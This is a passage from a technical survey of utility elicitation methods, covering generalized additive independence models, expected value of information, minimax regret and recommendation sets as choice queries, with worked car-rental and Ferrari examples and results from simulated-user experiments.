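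Local values from different factors are not yet comparable. Going from 0 to 1 raises utility by 0.8 for {make, body} but only by 0.6 for {body, seats}. To put them on one scale, the system needs the utility of each anchor as a complete outcome, with the other attributes at their defaults. That takes at most two global queries per factor, or one if the default is the worst outcome, as it is here. The terms are then

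u1(x1, x2) = 0.8 · v1(x1, x2)

u2(x2, x3) = 0.6 · [v2(x2, x3) − v2(x2, white)].

For the blue Ferrari with black seats, the sum is 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.6 · (2/3 − 1) = 0.2, which matches the table.

### Choosing the next question quickly

Braziunas and Boutilier's system asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether the local value of a blue Ferrari is above a threshold l, because they did not expect people to state exact probabilities. The system keeps a probability distribution over each local value and asks the question with the highest myopic expected value of information (EVOI).

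Computing EVOI means finding the best car after each possible answer to each possible question, which would be impractical if the program had to search billions of cars every time. The GAI structure avoids this because the distributions are independent, so an answer changes the mean of only one local value, which affects only its own factor's term. For each combination of that factor's attributes, the program calculates the most that the other factors can contribute. This maximum does not depend on the answer, so once it is known, the program only has to compare the combinations within that factor.

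Let v be the local value in question. A configuration that depends on it has utility d1 · v + d2, where d1 is the utility gap between the factor's anchors, with a plus or minus sign, and d2 is the expected value of everything else. Let m be the expected utility of the best configuration that the answer cannot affect. The best threshold is

l* = (m − d2) / d1,

provided that this lies between 0 and 1. At this local value, the two configurations tie, as in Chajewska and colleagues' result about the best l.

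Suppose a rental company has no red Ferraris, and the system knows everything about the buyer except v, the value of v1 for the blue Ferrari, which it believes is uniform between 0 and 1. The best alternative is the blue Porsche with white seats, so m = 0.6. A blue Ferrari with white seats has utility 0.8v, so the threshold is l* = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If the buyer says v is above 0.75, the Ferrari's expected utility rises to 0.7, which is 0.1 more than the Porsche's. The probability of this answer is 0.25, so the question is worth 0.25 · 0.1 = 0.025. Asking whether v is above 0.5 is worth nothing, even though yes and no are equally likely, because a yes raises the Ferrari's expected utility only to 0.6, the same as the Porsche's.

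The reason is easy to see when d1 is positive. Raising l slightly stops the system from picking the uncertain car when v is just above the old threshold. This helps as long as that car is worse than the alternative at that v, so the benefit ends where the two tie. The argument works for any smooth distribution. Braziunas and Boutilier used mixtures of uniform distributions, as Boutilier had in 2002. Their formula leaves out a case that can arise when three or more factors overlap, in which the same answer raises the value of some configurations and lowers that of others. The best threshold may then be where two of these configurations tie.

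### The car-rental experiment

The car-rental model has 13 factors with at most five attributes each. Some combinations of attributes are not allowed, so finding the best car requires a search even when the utility function is known. Computing EVOI took around one second, fast enough for a conversation with a customer.

Braziunas and Boutilier tested the method on simulated users with three kinds of prior for the local values: a random mixture of five uniform distributions, a single uniform distribution, and a mixture of ten uniform distributions that approximated a bell curve with a random center. For each kind, they drew 30 utility functions and used them to generate truthful answers to 100 questions. They compared EVOI with a strategy that chose a factor and a combination at random and set l to the expected local value.

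EVOI questions cut the error (how far the recommended car falls short of the best one) by at least half after 50 questions, while random questions cut it by at most 20% after 100. This comparison combines two advantages of EVOI, which chooses both what to ask about and the threshold. The random strategy always sets the threshold at the mean, a choice that was worthless in the Ferrari example.

EVOI fell to zero after an average of 20 to 30 questions, possibly too early, as in the seven-outcome problem. The program then picked the next question at random.

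The experiment assigned no cost to questions, and a realistic cost would have ended the sessions much sooner. With uniform priors, the initial error was around 13% of the optimal utility. If each question cost 0.01, as in Boutilier's bidding problem, eliminating this error would justify at most about 13 questions. With the bell-shaped priors, the initial error was only slightly above 2%, enough to justify about two.

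The program was also given the factors and the utilities of all the anchors. With a real customer, finding the anchor utilities could take 26 global queries, each describing complete cars with 26 attributes, before the first local question. The simulated users never made mistakes, and their utilities came from the same priors that the program used. Those priors were independent, which made the computation fast, but an answer about one combination could not help predict the value of another. Braziunas and Boutilier listed noisy answers, inconsistent answers and studies with real users as future work.

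Gonzales and Perny had questioned whether suitable priors exist, pointing out that a company manager facing a decision is unlikely to have a distribution over other managers' utilities. In *GUIDE* (2026), Tiwari and Jabarian use a language model to help set up the relevant dimensions and the priors, but they tested this only on simulated investors. Braziunas and Boutilier later did without priors in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2007).

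### Learning the factors

Braziunas and Boutilier thought methods for finding the factors were of primary importance, because their own method cannot start until the factors are known. *Using and Learning GAI-Decompositions for Representing Ordinal Rankings* (Bigot, Fargier and colleagues, 2012) gives an algorithm that learns a GAI model from rankings in polynomial time if the size of the factors has a known limit. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016) studies factors of at most two attributes. It shows that the terms can always be nonnegative and move in the same direction as overall utility if the ranking of each attribute's values never depends on the other attributes. The Ferrari buyer's preferences fail this condition, because the better color depends on the make.

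Herin and colleagues set no limit on factor size. Their program learns the factors and their terms from examples that a person has rated. Every term must average zero over each of its attributes, which prevents utility from being moved between terms. Any effect of body color alone must then go in its own term. The program starts with every possible group of attributes and uses a penalty to discard most of them.

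They tested it on artificial utility functions with ten attributes and factors of up to five attributes, using 140 slightly noisy ratings for each function. On average, fewer than 20% of the factors it selected were spurious. On a real dataset of lecturer evaluations, its average error was 0.124, compared with 0.171 for a model that included every pair of attributes and 0.235 for linear regression. On psychological ratings of job candidates, linear regression did slightly better.

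This approach would be hard to apply to the car-rental problem, because its 26 attributes form about 67 million possible groups, compared with 1,023 for ten attributes. The program also learns from ratings of complete alternatives, which local queries are meant to avoid. Herin (2025), in *Learning Preference Models*, extended the method to comparisons between pairs of alternatives, which are easier to give than ratings, and described learning GAI models with factors of any size as "still understudied".

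*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) derives independence from knowledge of causes instead of from a person's choices. In one example, a doctor considers an antibiotic that may relieve symptoms or cause an adverse reaction. Once we know whether each of these happens, a risk factor for the reaction should make no difference to the value of giving the drug. A system could use this approach to decide which attributes to treat as independent before it asks any questions, but only if the causal model includes every effect that the attributes have in common. For the Ferrari buyer, the model would need to include something like the pleasure of looking at the car, which depends on make and color together.

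## Worst-case regret compared with expected value

Minimax regret does not need a prior, so it avoids Gonzales and Perny's objection. The system keeps the set U of utility functions that fit the person's answers so far, and makes no judgment about which of them are more likely. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, define the rule in three steps:

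- The pairwise regret of choosing x instead of x′ is the largest value of u(x′) − u(x) over all u in U.
- The maximum regret of x is its largest pairwise regret against any available option.
- The minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret of any available option.

The system recommends the option that achieves this minimum. If the person's true utility function is in U, the recommended option is worse than the best option by at most the minimax regret. For options with uncertain outcomes, u(x) is the expected utility of x.

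### Where the rules disagree

Suppose a safe option is worth 0.6 and another option, s, could be worth anything from 0 to 1. The person can lose at most 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 by taking the safe option and at most 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 by taking s, so the safe option minimizes the maximum regret. A Bayesian system whose prior for the value of s has a mean of 0.8 picks s.

With one safe and one uncertain option, minimax regret picks the uncertain one only if the middle of its range is above the safe value. Maximizing expected value under a uniform prior leads to the same choice, but the two rules can disagree when there is a third option. If the safe option is worth 0.45 and the uncertain option, s, could be worth anything from 0 to 1, the maximum regret is 0.55 for the safe option and 0.45 for s, so minimax regret picks s. Expected value also picks s, whose mean is 0.5. If another uncertain option, t, is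 added with the same range, s might be worth 0 when t is worth 1, so the maximum regret of s rises to 1, and t has the same maximum regret. The safe option's is still 0.55, so minimax regret switches from s to the safe option, although it does not choose t. Expected value still ranks s above the safe option, because adding t does not change the mean of s.

Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that minimax regret violates this "principle of irrelevant alternatives", and that critics consider it too cautious. They defend it mainly on practical grounds. A reasonable prior is hard to construct for a wide class of users, and computing with one requires approximations, whereas bounds on utilities are easier to obtain and maintain. They also argue that a good average result is little comfort to a person who gets a bad one. Procurement clients of automated elicitation systems had objected to "leaving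 money on the table", even when this was unlikely, and wanted a guaranteed limit on the loss.

The guarantee depends on correct answers. Suppose the safe option is worth 0.6 and u(s) is 0.9, but the person mistakenly denies that u(s) is above 0.7. The system calculates that the safe option can lose at most 0.1, when it actually loses 0.3. If the person later says that u(s) is above 0.8, no utility function fits both answers. A Bayesian system that assumes answers are sometimes wrong never rules out 0.9, so later answers can correct the mistake. The systematic errors that Hines describes would mislead both kinds of system.

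Minimax regret also needs a common scale for utility functions, because it compares the size of losses under different functions. In the earlier example with hypotheses H1 and H2, doubling the numbers under H2 changes the minimax-regret choice from A to B, just as it changes the choice based on averages. Evidence that H2 is unlikely would not reduce this effect, because a hypothesis has full weight until an answer rules it out.

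### Using a prior only to choose questions

A system can use probabilities to choose its questions and still base its recommendation on regret. Wang and Boutilier (2003) tested this with standard gambles in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*. To find the pairwise regret of choosing one decision over a rival, the program gives each outcome the highest utility the answers allow if the rival is more likely to produce it, and the lowest otherwise.

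They compared three myopic ways of rating a question: by the reduction in minimax regret after the less helpful answer, by the unweighted average of the reductions after yes and no, and by the expected reduction, which weights each answer by its probability.

The choice matters when, for example, a safe option is worth 0.6 and two others, s and t, could each be worth anything from 0 to 1. The system would recommend the safe option, with a maximum regret of 0.4. If it asks whether u(s) is above l, a no leaves the minimax regret at 0.4 for every l, because t may still be worth 1. A yes lowers the minimax regret only if l is above 0.6, in which case the system switches to s and the regret becomes 1 − l.

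A system that scores each question by its less helpful answer gives every question a score of zero and stops with regret at 0.4. If it instead weights the two answers equally, the score is highest at l = 1, where a yes would eliminate all regret. But u(s) cannot be above 1, so the system gets a no, learns nothing and chooses the same question again. With a uniform distribution, the expected reduction in regret is (1 − l)(l − 0.6), which peaks at l = 0.8. A yes then halves the regret, while a no leaves it at 0.4 but limits u(s) to 0.8, so that either answer to a question about t can now reduce it. Wang and Boutilier proved that as long as minimax regret is above zero, some question has a positive expected reduction.

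Forty simulated users each answered up to 40 questions in a three-good version of Boutilier's bidding problem. With expected reduction, the average guarantee fell below 0.1 within 20 questions and to about 0.04 after 40. True regret, the actual shortfall from the user's best decision, fell below 10% after five questions and nearly to zero within 20. The plain average often stalled, and its guarantee was still 0.18 after 40 questions, worse than asking at random. The worst-case rating stalled within five questions in every run, with an average guarantee of 0.8 and an average true regret of 0.3.

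The guarantee takes 20 questions instead of five. If each question subtracted 0.01 from utility, as in Boutilier's version of the problem, the 15 extra questions would subtract 0.15, more than the average loss that remained after the first five. They are worth asking only for someone who values the guarantee itself.

Wang and Boutilier also tested what happens when the prior is wrong. The system chose among 20 flight options from Toronto to San Francisco, with 64 possible outcomes covering delays, missed connections, ground travel time and lost hotel rooms. The users' utilities came from a narrow bell-shaped distribution. When the system used a rough approximation of that distribution to choose questions, true regret reached zero within four questions in every run. When it wrongly assumed a uniform distribution, regret still fell very quickly, much faster than with random questions.

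A wrong prior can only waste questions in this method. The guarantee still holds because the recommendation depends only on the bounds. The test used a vague, uniform prior, so it does not show how many questions a prior concentrated on the wrong values would waste.

### Regret in GAI models

Boutilier and colleagues showed that GAI structure makes regret much easier to compute, because pairwise regret is a sum over factors when each term has its own bounds. In their example, a product can have features A, B and C, and the factors are {A, B} and {B, C}. The first factor's value is between 9 and 17 if the product has both A and B, and between 10 and 11 if it has B without A. The second factor's value is between 0 and 10 if the product has B without C, and between 2 and 4 if it has both.

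Choosing the product with A and B over the one with only B has a pairwise regret of 11 − 9 = 2, because the two differ only in the first factor. The large uncertainty about B without C cancels because it affects both products equally. Compared with the product with B and C, the second factor adds 4 − 0 = 4, for a total regret of 6. The product with A and B has a maximum regret of 7, the lowest of the five allowed combinations of these features.

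These bounds treat each term as if it had a meaning of its own, which it does not when factors overlap. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* corrects this by placing bounds on local values and anchor utilities instead. It proposes four types of question, which for the Ferrari buyer would be:

- **Local bound:** with white seats, do you prefer a blue Ferrari to a given gamble between a red Ferrari and a red Porsche?
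- **Local comparison:** with white seats, do you prefer a blue Ferrari or a blue Porsche?
- **Anchor bound:** do you prefer this complete car, which is an anchor for one factor, to a given gamble between the best and worst cars overall?
- **Anchor comparison:** which of these two complete cars, anchors for different factors, do you prefer?

The first two are local queries and the last two are global.

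To compute the maximum regret of a car, the program has to search over rival cars and utility functions together. Each factor's term multiplies the gap between its anchors by a combination of local values, and both may be unknown. Because the gap is never negative, the program can find the worst local values for each factor separately with a small linear program, provided no answer links local values from different factors. It then solves a mixed integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, in this case zeros and ones that record which attributes the rival car has.

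The program searches repeatedly for the car with the lowest maximum regret. It picks the best car against a short list of rivals, each paired with a utility function that favors it. It then looks for a rival that would cause more regret, adds it to the list, and picks again. When it finds no such rival, it recommends the current car. The whole search takes about one second on the car-rental problem.

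To choose the next question, the program considers only the unknown quantities that affect the comparison between the recommended car and its worst rival. It asks about the one that could reduce the regret most. Boutilier and colleagues had found that this approach worked much better in practice than always halving the widest interval, although halving has stronger theoretical guarantees.

On the car-rental problem, minimax regret averaged over 20 simulated users fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Local queries were enough to achieve this if they included bound queries. Local comparisons, which are easier to answer, worked well for about the first ten questions. Only strategies with global queries about anchors brought regret to zero, because local values alone cannot be compared across factors.

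These results do not show that regret works better than the Bayesian method on the same problem. Braziunas and Boutilier's 2005 experiment measured the actual shortfall from the best car, while the 2007 figure is the largest shortfall still consistent with the users' answers. The two can differ greatly for the same recommendation, as they did in the bidding results. The simulated users differed too. In 2005 their utilities came from the system's own priors and the system knew every anchor utility exactly, whereas in 2007 it began with random bounds on the anchors. A fair comparison would give both methods the same users and measure true regret after each question.

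### A study with real people

All of these results come from simulated users who answer perfectly. Braziunas and Boutilier (2010), in *Assessing regret-based preference elicitation with the UTPREF recommendation system*, tested the approach on 40 people. UTPREF used a GAI model of students' preferences and minimax regret to recommend rental accommodation. The study examined whether the system found optimal or nearly optimal apartments, whether people understood and accepted minimax regret, and whether questions that are strictly valid for GAI models gave more accurate results than simpler ones.

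Braziunas and Boutilier concluded that minimax regret was effective and that users found it understandable and appealing. But the simpler questions, whose meaning is ambiguous in a GAI model, performed as well as the valid ones. This weakens the practical case for specifying the conditioning set in every local query, although a study of 40 people could easily miss a modest difference.

### Recommending and asking at the same time

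A shopping website often shows several products at once. The customer may buy one, and their choice also reveals something about their preferences. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, proved that under certain conditions the best set of k options to recommend is also a myopically best question that asks the person to choose among k options. Under those conditions, showing the products that the customer is most likely to want does not conflict with showing those that would reveal the most.

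In the Bayesian version, a set S has two values:

Value as a recommendation = Σ Pr(x chosen) · EU(x, P given x chosen)

Value as a question = Σ Pr(x chosen) · MEU(P given x chosen)

Both sums are over the options x in S. In the first, the person receives the option they choose. In the second, the system uses the choice to update its beliefs and then recommends the best option available, which may not be in S. Using a set as a question is therefore worth at least as much as using it as a recommendation.

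The proof improves a set by replacing each option with whatever the system would recommend if the person chose it. Suppose two kinds of customer are equally likely. The first kind gives options A, B, C and D utilities of 1, 0, 0.6 and 0.4, and the second gives them 0, 1, 0.4 and 0.6. Offering C and D is worth 0.6 as a recommendation but 1 as a question, because the system can infer from the choice whether to recommend A or B. Replacing C with A and D with B gives a set that is worth 1 both as a recommendation and as a question.

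If people choose correctly, the new set used as a recommendation is always worth at least as much as the old set used as a question. From the new set, a person can take the option the system would have recommended after their choice from the old set, or one they like better. No question with k options can therefore be worth more than the best recommendation set of size k.

The same argument applies to minimax regret. The regret of a set is the largest possible gap in utility between the best available option and the best option in the set. The set's rating as a question is the largest minimax regret that could remain after the user chooses from it. The set with the lowest regret as a recommendation is again an optimal question.

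The Bayesian version can account for noise in people's answers, but the regret version does not do so directly. If people pick each wrong option with a small constant probability, the Bayesian result still holds for sets of at most k options. In the logistic model, where mistakes are more likely between options of similar utility, the best recommendation set is only a nearly optimal question, but Viappiani and Boutilier found that the loss was small in practice.

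The result also saves computation. With 506 options, finding the best question directly took two weeks, and finding the best recommendation set took two days. Repeating the replacement step until the set stopped changing took 0.05 seconds but can end at a set that is not the best. The last step of Vendrov and colleagues' method, which turns imaginary items into real ones, is the same replacement. For minimax regret, *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) suggests starting the replacements from the recommended option and its worst rival. The resulting question is provably no worse than asking the person to compare those two.

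The theorem covers one question at a time, so a system still needs to plan ahead. In Boutilier's seven-outcome example, no single standard gamble question is worth asking, but asking the person to choose between d1 and the safe option d7 is. The person has a one in six chance of picking d1, which would raise the utility of the decision by 0.2, so the question is worth about 0.033, more than the 0.02 penalty for asking it. A myopic system would keep testing one gamble at a time this way and need 3.33 questions on average to find the right one, compared with 2.67 for the plan that looks ahead.
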